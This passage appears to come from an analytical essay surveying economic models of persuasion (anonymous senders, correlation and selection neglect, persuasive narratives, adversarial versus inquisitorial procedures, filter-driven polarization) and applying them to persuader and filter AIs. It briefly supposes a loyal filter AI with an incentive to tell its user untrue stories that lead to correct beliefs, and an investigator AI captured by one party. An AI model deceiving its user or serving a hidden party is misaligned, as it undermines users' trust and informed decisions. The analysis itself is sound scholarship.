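Crowding can also separate messages from their sources. *Babel* (Kwiek, 2025) studies a receiver who knows each sender's signal but sees only one message, chosen at random, and isn't told who sent it. Unlike the senders in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, an anonymous sender can reduce the information his rivals reveal.

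In the trial, two opposed lawyers with free evidence brought out the whole truth. If they instead send anonymous reports, the judge sees only one report per case, and it is equally likely to come from either lawyer. The prosecutor reports truthfully, while the defence lawyer always reports "guilty". Out of 100 cases, the judge sees "guilty" 65 times, 50 times from the defence lawyer and 15 from the prosecutor. Only 30 of those 65 defendants (46%) are guilty, so she acquits them all. Her accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, and no guilty person is convicted.

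The defence lawyer wins by making accusations worthless. This works against a truthful prosecutor once more than 43% of the reports come from the defence. A battery maker with a real safety fault could do the same by flooding a forum with invented complaints about every brand. Kwiek takes each side's share of reports as given, but cheap AI writing would let a well-funded party increase its own.

The tactic also depends on messages keeping their ordinary meaning. Otherwise the prosecutor could start using "innocent" to mean guilty, and the defence lawyer would have to follow him. Kwiek shows that such a contest may never settle.

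Noise can fail if the informative side has room to strengthen its own messages. Kwiek describes two groups campaigning against a politician suspected of corruption. One group only wants him to lose the election, while the other wants to end his career. Suppose the voter's prior belief that he is corrupt is 0.3, which is enough for her to vote him out, and she needs a belief of 0.5 to end his career. The moderate group already has the result it wants, so it sends only accusations, which makes accusations less informative. If it supplies 10% of the messages, the harsher group can compensate by raising the belief its own accusations would produce, if the voter knew their source, from 0.5 to 0.54. The voter still ends up with a belief of either 0 or 0.5, as she would if the moderates had stayed out.

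A more balanced debate can be less informative. When a supporter of the politician faces the harsher group, both may reveal something, because neither wants the middle outcome in which the politician merely loses. But each reveals less than he would alone, and the voter learns less from the two together than she would from either one alone. Kwiek's senders have only two messages to choose from, so the exact results may not carry over to richer arguments. The danger remains for a filter AI, which could create this anonymity itself by condensing 20 messages into one paragraph and dropping the names.

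*Bayesian Persuasion in the Digital Age* also models a receiver who knows every sender's signal but sees only one message, chosen at random. Senders can make their messages look alike, which leaves her unsure how informative hers is. A sender may then reveal more or less than he would if she knew who sent it.

The trial can show both effects. If an honest investigator writes half of the reports, the prosecutor benefits from the investigator's credibility. In his own 50 cases, the prosecutor can now implicate 30 of the 35 innocent defendants instead of 15, and the judge will still convict on every "guilty" report. If someone who always reports "guilty" writes a fifth of the reports instead, the prosecutor has to compensate for those uninformative reports, and he can implicate only 29% of the innocent defendants in his own cases, down from 43%.

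In both versions, the judge convicts 60% of defendants and is right 70% of the time. The honest investigator's work doesn't help her when she can't tell his reports from the prosecutor's. If a filter AI could correctly label each report's source, she would be right in all of the investigator's cases and 70% of the prosecutor's, or 85% overall.

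## What if people do not reason as Bayesians?

A householder who gets five anonymous favourable reports on a battery can't tell whether five laboratories tested it or one did and four websites copied the result. She should allow for both possibilities when she updates, but if she counts every report as independent evidence, the seller can manipulate her in ways that the prosecutor could never manipulate the judge.

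Bayes plausibility protected the judge by keeping her average belief in guilt at 30% whatever the prosecutor did. She loses that protection if she updates wrongly in a way he can predict. He can then shift her average belief, which is steering in the full sense, and can leave her making worse decisions than she would with no evidence. This differs from the problem of one of Collina and colleagues' users, who held correct beliefs but chose carelessly.

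### One study told five times

Suppose the householder starts with even odds that a battery would save her money, and one study doubles the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If she reads five accounts of that study and treats them as five studies, she doubles the odds five times and reaches 32 to 1, or 97%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out how far a sender can exploit a receiver who knows how reliable each message is by itself but believes that all the messages are independent. The sender commits to a rule for how the messages are correlated.

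In the trial, let the prosecutor run one investigation and have m witnesses report its result. If an innocent defendant produces a g with probability x, the judge multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/x for each witness. She convicts if

(3/7) × (1/x)^m ≥ 1

so the prosecutor can raise x to the m-th root of 3/7.

| Reports of the same result | Convictions per 100 cases | Correct verdicts | Judge's average belief in guilt |
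|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 30% |
| 2 | 76 | 54 | 38% |
| 5 | 89 | 41 | 45% |
| 10 | 94 | 36 | 47% |

Even one repetition leaves the judge less accurate than if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone. With enough repetitions, the prosecutor gets nearly every defendant convicted.

The graph method from the one-sender model still finds the prosecutor's best signal. The correct probabilities of guilt must average 30% even though the judge's beliefs don't, so Levy and colleagues plot the sender's payoff against the correct probability. With ten reports, the step in the prosecutor's value function drops from 0.5 to about 0.32, because the judge now convicts people whose correct probability of guilt is 32%.

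Other errors in weighing evidence have similar effects. A judge who squares the strength of a single result gives the prosecutor 76 convictions, the same number he gets from two reports. If she instead underreacts and takes the square root of its strength, the prosecutor has to bring better evidence. He can then implicate only 13 innocent defendants in 100 cases, and she is right 87% of the time. Her underreaction works like a filter with a high standard, so an AI that corrected it would lower her accuracy back to 70%.

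A persuader would have to know which kind of receiver it faces. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chatted with an AI persuader. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then partly reverted.

### Sources that disagree by arrangement

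Repetition is the crudest way to exploit correlation neglect. Levy and colleagues prove that a sender with enough messages can, in nearly every case, give the receiver almost any belief, including the opposite of the truth.

A saboteur could secretly coordinate ten review sites, each known to be right about batteries 60% of the time. When a battery is good, two thirds of the time he has four sites praise it and six pan it, and the rest of the time he has all ten praise it. When a battery is bad, he swaps the praise and the criticism. Each site is still right 60% of the time, so it keeps its reputation.

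A reader who starts with even odds and sees six sites disagree with four puts the odds at more than 2 to 1 in favour of the majority. She is therefore confidently wrong two-thirds of the time. The saboteur could have misled her this way only a third of the time with one source, and half the time with three.

Yet anyone who knew the arrangement could always tell from the ten reviews whether a battery is good, because exactly four sites praise a battery only when it is good. A filter AI could help the reader a great deal here without blocking any reviews.

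The filter would have to do more than spot duplicates, though. Copies of one press release are easy to group and paraphrases are harder, but the ten reviews aren't copies at all, and they disagree with one another. To group them, the filter would have to look for common owners or funding, or detect that across many products the sites always either split four to six or agree completely, which independent sites would not do. The filter can also group too much. If the five reports on the battery came from five independent studies, 97% was the right answer, and a filter that merged them would hold the householder at 67%.

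The theorem describes a worst case, since the receiver suspects nothing and the sender can send as many messages as he wants, but hidden coordination does happen. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, cites the Guardian's report on Facebook campaigns for a no-deal Brexit that looked like separate grassroots groups. The campaigns shared an administrator who worked for the political consultant Lynton Crosby's firm.

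### Does a rival campaign help?

The same paper also models a contest between two campaigns that want opposite votes. Each coordinates half of the messages that a swing voter sees. She has no initial leaning and treats the messages as independent, so she votes with the majority of them. If the messages are evenly split, she can find out the truth before voting.

If the voter were a correct Bayesian, the two campaigns would reveal the truth every time, as the two lawyers did. But this voter only counts messages. If one campaign sent a predictable number of favourable messages, the other could adjust its own number to tip the majority, so both randomise how many they send. The paper's formulas give the following shares of wrong votes when each message is right 60% of the time. The column for independent sources is a binomial calculation with the same rule for ties.

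| Messages | Independent sources | One campaign | Two opposed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 33% | 27% |
| 100 | 2% | 39% | 31% |

With ten messages, a lone campaign wins 83% of votes although the facts favour it only half the time. Adding a rival brings its share back to 50%, which removes the unfair advantage but leaves most of the voters' errors. Two campaigns with a hundred messages between them mislead the voter more often than they did with ten, even though a hundred independent sources would leave her almost always right.

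In this case, the rival mostly adds noise. A filter AI would help the voter more than the rival does if it told her which campaign sent each message and also had information on how each campaign chooses its mix of messages.

### Hearing nothing and thinking nothing of it

Sellers can benefit from withholding information as well as from repeating it. Suppose a laboratory scores batteries from 1 to 5, and all scores are equally common. Each seller can publish his battery's score or stay silent, but he can't lie.

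If buyers are careful, sellers publish nearly every score. A seller whose battery scored 5 publishes. Buyers then expect unpublished scores to average 2.5, so sellers with a 3 or a 4 do better to publish too. Now an unpublished score must be a 1 or a 2, and the seller with a 2 publishes to avoid being taken for a 1. Only the worst battery goes without a published score, and buyers can infer that it scored 1.

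A buyer who treats silence as uninformative guesses 3 whenever she sees no score, so sellers with a 1 or a 2 withhold their scores. Her beliefs then average 3.6, although the batteries average 3. This is selection neglect, a failure to ask why some evidence is missing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested a game like this in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended closely on those predictions. A persuader AI with sales records from thousands of households could presumably predict such mistakes at least as well.

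According to the published abstract, receivers lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. The householder buys one battery and gets no such feedback, but a filter AI that serves many households can learn how silent sellers' batteries turn out. In a 2015 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues also reported that receivers drew better conclusions when they could see how often senders disclosed each level of quality. The abstract of the 2021 version doesn't mention this result, so the result is only a tentative reason to expect warnings about missing evidence to work.

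A filter AI seems well able to write a note such as "most makers publish a cold-weather test, and this one hasn't." But a small new maker may have published nothing because it couldn't afford the test, and a householder who had learned to treat every missing result as a bad one would rule out its battery unfairly. The filter needs to know whether a result exists, which it could learn from a public register of tests.

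A rival corrects selection neglect only if he has the missing result, as the defence lawyer with the complete file does. A battery maker usually can't see a competitor's laboratory reports, and it doesn't want to publicise a fault that its own batteries share.

### A story for the facts she already has

Someone who knows all the facts may still adopt another person's interpretation of them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who discloses nothing new and only proposes a way to interpret the data. The paper calls such an interpretation a "model", meaning a rule for how likely the data were in each state.

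In their example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. She begins by regarding every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the entrepreneur's chance has stayed the same throughout, as it has in this example, the sixth startup has a 57% chance of succeeding. But the entrepreneur claims that something changed after the second failure. If the investor accepts this, she counts only the three successes, and her estimate rises to 80%.

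The investor compares the accounts by how probable each makes the record she has seen. That exact run of failures and successes had a probability of 1.7% under the true account and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's, so she adopts his. She doesn't adjust for his having chosen the breaking point after seeing the results.

More data may not protect the listener, because a longer record gives a persuader more points at which to claim that everything changed. The true explanation is also at a disadvantage when luck plays a large part, because any particular record looks improbable if it arose mostly by chance.

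A story can only persuade so much, because an interpretation that makes the data unsurprising also gives the receiver less reason to change her mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody can use a single successful free throw to convince her that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because plenty of ordinary players make free throws.

Rival persuaders run into this limit because each has to offer an explanation that fits the evidence better than the other's, and the explanations that fit best move beliefs least. Competition therefore tends to "neutralize the data", as Schwartzstein and Sunderam put it. The receiver stays near her prior however much evidence there is, even though she could have learned something from the facts if nobody had explained them.

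Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader who wants the receiver to hold correct beliefs is often better off telling an untrue story that leads to them, because the receiver may reject the true story for a rival's that fits the data more closely. A loyal filter AI would have the same incentive to tell its user untrue stories.

The filter could instead show the investor all five stories, one in which the entrepreneur's chance of success never changed and four in which it changed at different points. Suppose nine entrepreneurs in ten keep the same chance throughout and the rest are equally likely to change at any of the four points. If the investor weighs each story by how common it is and how well it fits the record, her estimate is 61%, close to the right answer. If she gives all five equal weight, it is 74%. The filter therefore needs data on how often such changes happen, and without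 it averaging helps only a little. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider receivers who average over stories, and find that their main results change little.

A persuader can even prepare his stories in advance. Aina's *Tailored Stories* gives the example of a politician who wants voters to accept him as the legitimate president. Before the election, he might tell them both that the count is honest and that his enemies may rig it, so that they have a reason to accept him whether he wins or loses the count. A correct Bayesian can't become more convinced by every possible result. Aina works out how far such stories can move beliefs across the possible results and finds a definite limit.

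A story's appeal can depend on more than how well it fits the data. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler treat narratives as diagrams of what causes what and, according to Schwartzstein and Sunderam, assume that the public favours hopeful ones. Suppose homes with batteries have lower electricity bills. The hopeful story is that batteries cut bills. A duller story is that people with solar panels tend to buy batteries, and that the panels cut the bills. Both fit the same figures, so a rival who offers the duller story may lose even if he is right. A filter AI would help more by finding bills from homes that have panels but no battery.

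### Why listening well may take a machine

People could in principle come up with their own readings of the evidence and compare them with the seller's. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, offers a reason why they often don't. A persuader has a list of facts and wants to know whether some selection from it would raise the receiver's belief in a claim above a given level. Checking one selection is quick, but finding one that works can require searching through all of them, and 40 facts allow more than a trillion selections.

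Wojtowicz's theorem is that this problem is NP-complete. Roughly, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The written proof has a gap, because it treats sets that share no common element as if no two of them overlapped. The result still holds, and can be proved using a standard hard problem called set cover. Each fact a seller could cite rules out some of the ways a battery might disappoint, but also some of the ways it might turn out well. So he needs a small collection of facts that together rule out every way the battery might disappoint, and finding the smallest such collection is set cover.

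This describes the worst case. The search is easy if the facts are separate test scores, because the seller can quote the highest ones. It becomes hard when each fact changes what the others mean, as in a complicated lawsuit. In such cases, a persuader AI that searches faster than any lawyer has a real advantage over a person who can only check what it gives her.

Her own AI could search for the best selection of facts on the other side. If it has the facts that the seller left out, it could instead skip the search and update on the whole list at once, which is an easy calculation in Wojtowicz's model. A person can't keep 40 interacting facts in mind, but an AI can, and it can give her the resulting probability with the few facts that matter most.

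Persuaders face difficulties too. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024), Hossain, Wang and colleagues prove that when senders' messages are independent given the state, finding a sender's best reply to his rivals' signals is NP-hard, even if there are only two senders and a small error is allowed. The receiver's task in their model is easier, since she knows every signal and only has to apply Bayes' rule. In the trial, rivalry brought out the truth because each lawyer could work out how to exploit the doubt the other had left. When there are many possible states and actions, even capable persuader AIs may miss such replies, so the householder can't count on them to correct each other.

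## Are two opposed advocates better than one neutral investigator?

A householder who can't count on rival sellers to correct each other might prefer one neutral AI that investigates on everyone's behalf. Courts have used both arrangements. In an adversarial procedure, each side gathers and presents its own evidence, and the judge decides based on that evidence. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge investigates. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) traces the distinction to twelfth-century Europe. England and the United States now lean toward the adversarial model and France and Germany toward the inquisitorial one, although French and German judges still get much of their evidence from the parties.

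### Why one searcher may stop halfway

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes an economic argument for advocates, based on the cost of getting somebody to look for evidence on both sides of a question.

Suppose a housing cooperative can expand its small battery scheme, scrap it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to expand and, independently, a good reason to scrap. Looking for either reason takes effort the searcher values at $100 and turns up hard evidence 30% of the time. If the cooperative hears one reason, it acts on it. If it hears both or neither, it leaves the scheme alone. It can't observe effort or enforce a contract that pays for evidence, so it has to base pay on its final decision.

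Let the cooperative hire an advocate for each side and pay him only if his side wins. If both search, he wins when he finds something and his opponent doesn't. With x as the chance that a search succeeds, K as its cost and w as the reward, he searches if

x(1 − x)w ≥ K

which here requires a reward of about $476. He collects it 21% of the time, so he expects $100, exactly what the search costs him. The cooperative pays $200 on average for both searches.

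Now let one person do both searches for a reward w whenever the scheme changes. If he does both, a change follows with probability 2x(1 − x), because two findings cancel. If he does only one, a change follows with probability x. So he does the second search only if

2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K, or x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K

The reward has to rise to $833, and the cooperative pays $350 on average for $200 worth of work. If a search succeeds half the time or more, no reward is large enough.

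The problem gets worse if he can see the first result before he starts the second search. Once he has found a reason to expand, he will keep looking only if leaving the scheme alone pays more than changing it. If he has found nothing, he will keep looking only if changing it pays more, so no single reward will keep him looking in both cases. Paying more for one change than for the other doesn't help either, because he then skips the search that could cost him the larger reward.

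*Partisan Advocates* extends this comparison to contracts that also pay for the information itself and finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

Advocates have a similar weakness when a search takes time. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) point out that an early discovery by one side discourages the other from searching, because the best it can then achieve is the status quo. To keep both searching, the decision-maker has to reward them for the status quo too, and they may then collect a reward without finding anything.

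In the cooperative's case, suppose each reason exists half the time and a search finds an existing reason 60% of the time. With two rounds of searching, each advocate expects to receive about $583 for work that costs him $170. The overpayment disappears if the advocates take turns, because the cooperative can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first one found. But each side then gets only one round of searching unless the cooperative waits longer for its answer. A longer search brings back some of the overpayment. Beniers and colleagues see the same turn-taking in government budgets, where ministries argue for spending before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

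### What silence gives away

A neutral investigator can do worse than two opposed advocates, even if the investigator costs nothing. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, models an arbitrator who is, on average, as well informed as the opposing parties. The adversarial procedure does strictly better than the inquisitorial one in his model because the arbitrator can decide which side has to prove its case.

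In a simplified example, a battery is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The company knows which it is 90% of the time, and a consumer group knows 10% of the time. Like Milgrom and Roberts's lawyers, both can publish proof or stay silent, but neither can forge it. A neutral investigator would learn the truth 50% of the time, the average of the two.

| How the householder decides | Correct decisions |
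|---|---|
| Follows the investigator, and guesses if he found nothing | 75% |
| Hears both sides, and assumes a fault unless the company proves otherwise | 95% |
| Hears both sides, and assumes the battery is sound unless the group proves otherwise | 55% |
| Hears both sides, and guesses if neither proves anything | 75% |

With the burden of proof on the company, she decides wrongly only when the battery is sound and the company doesn't know it. She can infer a lot from a well-informed company's silence, but nothing from an investigator's failure to find anything. She has to know which side is better informed, though, and she has to interpret silence correctly, which many receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment didn't do. If both sides know the truth half the time, she is right 75% of the time under either procedure. The 1997 working paper, also called *Adversarial and Inquisitorial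 Procedures in Arbitration*, finds increasing returns to what an interested party knows but not to what the arbitrator knows.

Her decision can be right even if the fact never comes out. If the battery is faulty, the group proves it only 10% of the time, whereas an investigator would find the fault half the time. If the group, rather than the other side, knew about the fault 90% of the time, the adversarial procedure would expose far more faults than the investigator. So an investigator is better at exposing a fact when only the side it would hurt is likely to know it.

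Shin's theory also implies that adversarial and inquisitorial procedures should respond differently when the decisive fact stays hidden. Block and Parker (2000) examined that prediction in a laboratory comparison of the two, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*.

### Half the stake goes on the fight

The economist Gordon Tullock criticised adversarial trials for duplicating work and producing too much misleading information. Parisi calculates how much the parties spend, using a model similar to Skaperdas and Vaidya's. Each party's share of the disputed sum equals its share of the total effort, but Parisi lets each side choose how much to spend.

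If R is the sum in dispute and each side is already spending E, a side that spends another dollar gains R/(4E). Each side therefore stops at E = R/4, where another dollar gains only a dollar. In a dispute over $100,000, each spends $25,000, and their efforts cancel. Five rivals competing for a single award together spend 80% of its value.

This result does not depend on the price of evidence, so the two sides together would still spend half the stake if AI made evidence cheaper for both. If the price falls to a quarter of its former level for the company alone, each side spends only $16,000, but the company gets 80% of the disputed sum. Low spending can therefore mean that one side has little chance.

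Parisi gives the judge's own findings a weight between 0 and 1, and the parties' spending falls in proportion to that weight. At a weight of 0.6, the two sides spend $20,000 in total instead of $50,000. But some of this spending helps the court reach the right decision, so reducing it isn't always an improvement. Parisi quotes Richard Posner's point that private search may produce too much or too little evidence, while an inquisitorial judge can in principle stop when more evidence is no longer worth its cost. Posner nevertheless defended the adversarial system in a debate with Tullock, partly because it leaves the decisions to the people who bear the costs and benefits, and partly because he doubted that judges would perform better with more power.

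Parisi concludes that the best procedure probably combines the judge's own findings with the parties' evidence. The judge's findings should count for more when the court is good at investigating, when evidence is expensive for the parties, or when many rivals want the same award. The parties' evidence should count for more in cases of wide social importance and when the court examines that evidence strictly. AI could shift the balance either way, since it can make an investigator more capable and the parties' evidence cheaper.

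### Hearing nobody, one side or both

In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011), "inquisitorial" means that the judge controls how much the parties say but does not investigate. In the model, a plaintiff and a defendant both know how much the defendant owes. Either can exaggerate, but doubling an exaggeration quadruples its cost. The judge expects the exaggeration and corrects for it exactly.

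Suppose preparing a report costs $100 and a party testifying alone spends $1,000 on exaggeration. If the judge hears both parties, he gives each report half the weight. Exaggeration then has half the effect, so each party exaggerates half as much and spends $250 on it. Either arrangement would lead the judge to the truth, but two reports cost $700 in total and one costs $1,100. If preparing a report costs $800, one report is cheaper, at $1,800 against $2,100. In general, two reports are cheaper when the fixed cost of a report is less than half of what a party testifying alone would spend on exaggeration. The judge should hear nobody if the errors from relying on his prior beliefs would cost less than the cheaper option.

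AI that drafts reports cheaply therefore strengthens the case for hearing both sides, and so does AI that makes lying easier. If a given exaggeration costs half as much, a lone witness exaggerates twice as far and spends twice as much in total. The judge still works out the truth, but the parties waste more money. A householder who doesn't know how much to discount could also be misled.

In the equilibrium that Emons and Fluet study, parties who can choose whether to testify never both do so. When the sum owed is close to what the judge already expects, neither testifies. Otherwise, only the party whom the facts favour does. Leaving the choice to the parties works better than the judge's all-or-nothing choice when accuracy matters moderately, and usually worse when it matters very little or a great deal. If lying and testifying are both easy and the judge starts out very uncertain, he does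 better to control the testimony however much accuracy matters. Emons and Fluet add that a judge who could also choose to let the parties decide would get the benefits of both procedures.

### When slanted evidence averages out

Jurors may not know how to discount a partisan's evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a biased jury that treats each side's selected evidence as if it were a random sample. This jury still reaches the decision it would make with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. They conclude that critics may overstate the harm done by biased juries and simple rules of thumb.

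The advocates' errors can cancel if the contest is symmetric. Suppose a test of a battery's yearly saving can be off by up to $300 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The company runs several tests and publishes the highest result, and a consumer group runs its own and publishes the lowest. The householder averages the two. The table gives each result's expected distance from the truth.

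| Company's tests | Group's tests | Company's published result | Group's published result | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $180 too high | $180 too low | Right on average |
| 9 | 1 | $240 too high | Right on average | $120 too high |
| 900 | 100 | $299 too high | $294 too low | $3 too high |

If tests cost the group nine times as much and both sides have the same budget, she overestimates the saving by $120. The bias nearly vanishes when both can run a hundred times as many tests, because no test can be off by more than $300. If errors instead follow a bell curve with the same spread, they have no such limit, and the bias falls only from about $129 to $61. Averaging would also fail if tests could overstate the saving by much more than they could understate it. A filter AI could use a register of tests to correct for the imbalance.

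A neutral investigator could run all the tests and report the average. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares this with a contest in which each side presents its most favourable evidence, and finds that neither method is always better. If each side runs 40 tests and no error exceeds $300, a decision-maker who sees only the two published results is typically off by about $10. An investigator who averages all 80 tests is typically off by $19, because the extremes locate the truth more precisely than the average does when errors have a sharp limit. With bell-curve errors, the investigator is still typically off by $19, but the decision-maker relying on the two extremes is off by nearly $60.

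### One AI for everybody

The householder's loyal AI and the seller's AI are both advocates. A shared fact-finding AI, perhaps run by a consumer agency, would be an investigator. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument against investigators may not apply to it, because an AI that follows an instruction to look for evidence on both sides needs no extra payment for the second search. But training could bring the problem back if a developer rewards the AI only when its report changes a user's decision. The AI would then get no reward for two findings that cancel out, as under the cooperative's contract.

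Dewatripont and Tirole's case for advocates also fits this setting less well because, as Kartik and colleagues note, their decision-maker can commit to paying the agents according to the outcome. The householder can't set the terms on which the seller's AI works, and her own AI may be only as good as she can afford. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at lower social cost. They still think the inquisitorial procedure may be better, because people's wealth limits what they can spend on their own investigations, and the result can be very unequal. A shared AI would give a poor household the same investigation as a rich one.

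Everyone involved would have to trust a neutral investigator. The householder must believe that the seller hasn't influenced it, and the seller must be willing to give it private test data without fearing that a competitor will see the data. Both must trust whoever can change its instructions. If each side has its own AI, the householder needs to trust only hers, provided it can verify the seller's evidence.

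The trial example illustrates how capture would reduce the judge's accuracy. Suppose an investigator AI reports the truth about every defendant unless the prosecutor has secretly taken control of it, in which case it always reports "guilty". Suppose also that the judge knows the chance of capture. If that chance is 10%, she still convicts on every "guilty" report and is right 93% of the time on average. If it is 3/7, she is right 70% of the time and convicts 60 defendants in 100 on average, the same as when the prosecutor designed the investigation himself. If it is higher than 3/7, she does best to ignore the investigator's reports.

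These averages combine two different situations. If nobody has captured the investigator, every verdict is right. If the prosecutor has captured it and the judge still believes it, she convicts everybody and is right only 30% of the time. Capturing a shared investigator also harms everyone who relies on it, rather than the single household harmed when a personal AI is captured. Personal AIs lose some of this advantage if thousands of households use the same underlying model.

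Capture may partly explain why the two legal systems exist. Parisi reports Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's suggestion that medieval France relied on state-employed judges because litigants could bribe or threaten local decision-makers, while England was peaceful enough to use juries. The French arrangement protected judges from litigants but made them dependent on the state. A public agency that ran an investigator AI could similarly shield it from sellers, but people would then need protection from the agency's own mistakes and interests.

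A mixed system can provide some of that protection by letting personal AIs check the shared one. If the defence lawyer's AI can expose half of the false "guilty" reports in the earlier case, where the chance of capture is 3/7, the judge convicts 45 defendants on average instead of 60, and her accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. Parisi assumes that the judge's and the parties' efforts reinforce each other in this way, because the judge's findings help the court tell which of the parties' evidence is sound.

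The shared investigator AI could also direct the advocates' work. In continental courts, the judge tells the parties which facts are still unclear, so they don't have to prove things that no longer matter. Similarly, the investigator might tell both sides that only a battery's cold-weather performance is in doubt, and leave the seller's AI to produce the test and the householder's AI to challenge it. The challenge will achieve little unless the householder's AI can see the raw data. If the seller's AI is more capable, any errors left uncorrected will tend to favour the seller.

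## Do loyal filters drive the two sides' beliefs apart?

If each household has its own AI instead of sharing one investigator, neighbours may read different things about the same battery. Suppose a householder and her neighbour both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the battery is a good buy, but she hopes it is and he hopes it isn't. Ten items about the battery appear, each from an independent source that is right 60% of the time. Six favour it and four don't.

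Each item multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in the direction it points, so someone who reads all ten ends up with odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, in favour. But each neighbour's filter AI drops half the items its principal won't like.

| Reader | Items for | Items against | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who reads everything | 6 | 4 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| The hopeful householder | 6 | 2 | about 5 to 1 | 84% |
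| Her doubtful neighbour | 3 | 4 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

She now wants to buy and he doesn't. But the householder can correct for her filter if she knows that ten items appeared and that it drops only unfavourable ones. She can then infer that the two missing items were unfavourable and return to odds of 2.25 to 1.

### Why selection alone isn't enough

Polarization here means that beliefs move systematically apart. It is limited by Bayes plausibility, the requirement that a person's posterior average to her prior. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2021) applies this requirement to people who get some of their news from friends who share selectively. If a listener knows how her friends select, the requirement still holds, and with unlimited news she learns the truth. Likewise, two people who share a prior and understand their own filters will sometimes disagree, but neither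 can expect their beliefs to drift apart.

People who start from different priors should also expect to come closer. Kartik, Lee and Suen's *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), a later version of their theorem on updating, shows that when both people see the same evidence, each expects better evidence to narrow the gap more. Suppose he thinks the battery has a 10% chance of being good, she thinks it has a 30% chance, and a test is right 80% of the time. A good result widens the gap from 20 points to 32, while a bad one narrows it to 7. He expects an average gap of 14 points after the test, and she expects 17.

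People seem to understand this only partly. In an experiment reported in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants predicted how someone with a different opinion would respond to new information. They expected the information to bring that person closer to their own view, even on politically charged statements, but they expected hardly any more movement when the source was more accurate. Someone who thinks this way has little reason to want her AI to send her neighbour better evidence.

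The neighbours' beliefs can still move in opposite directions if they disagree about whether the source is honest. Suppose a laboratory rates the battery poor. An honest laboratory gives that rating to 20% of good batteries and 80% of bad ones. A laboratory that secretly works for a rival maker gives it to 80% of good batteries and 20% of bad ones, because it attacks the products that threaten its client. Both neighbours start out thinking the battery has a 50% chance of being good, but she is 90% sure that the laboratory is honest and he is 90% sure that it isn't. After reading the rating, she puts the chance at 26% and he puts it at 74%.

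*Bayesian Polarization* (2025) explains why this example needs two questions, one about the battery and one about the laboratory. No shared piece of evidence can polarize Bayesians on a single question with a finite, ordered set of answers, but when there are several questions at once, they can polarize on all of them. Richard Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, finds that people who disagree about a source's bias can sometimes move further apart the longer they follow it. A filter AI that adopts its principal's opinion of each laboratory will preserve such a disagreement, but one that checks past ratings against how the batteries performed could settle it.

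### When nobody notices what is missing

In a model by Bowen and colleagues, a smaller mistake is enough to polarize beliefs. Some friends share all their news, while others withhold whatever contradicts their view. Listeners use Bayes' rule but underestimate how much news their friends receive, an error called selection neglect. A filter AI that drops unwelcome items acts like one of the selective friends.

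Whether the mistake matters in the long run depends on the quality of the news. Suppose ten new items appear every day, the battery is a bad buy, and the householder doesn't correct for what her filter leaves out. On an average day, four items wrongly favour the battery and six count against it, but her filter shows her only three of the six. She sees four items for and three against, so her odds that the battery is a good buy rise by half. After ten such days they stand at about 58 to 1. If the battery is a good buy, her neighbour goes wrong in the same way. In either case, the two become certain of opposite conclusions.

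If each item is right 70% of the time, the householder sees an average of three favourable items and 3.5 unfavourable ones a day, and eventually she learns the truth. She would not if items were right less than two thirds of the time. Bowen and colleagues prove that their model has a similar threshold for anyone whose selective friends lean mostly one way. They also show that even a small misperception leads people to the wrong answer if the news is unreliable enough. For example, suppose the number of items varies randomly from day to day, so the householder can't count the missing ones. If she thinks her filter drops 40% of unfavourable items when it really drops 50%, she ends up certain of the wrong answer if items are right less than about 53% of the time.

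Higher-quality news can increase disagreement before reducing it. If most people initially share the same false belief, those with the mildest filters learn the truth first and disagree with the others until they learn it too.

A filter AI could itself raise the quality by summarising. If it read all ten items each day and reported only which side more of them supported, tossing a coin for ties, its verdict would be right 73% of the time. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so the householder would learn the truth even if the AI then hid half of the verdicts she disliked. Bowen and colleagues likewise find that news aggregators can reduce polarization, even though a summary loses detail.

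Telling the householder that two items are missing may only partly correct her belief. Bowen and colleagues report an experiment by Benjamin Enke in which reminders about selection led subjects to allow for it, but not fully. Her AI could instead give her the corrected figure of 69%.

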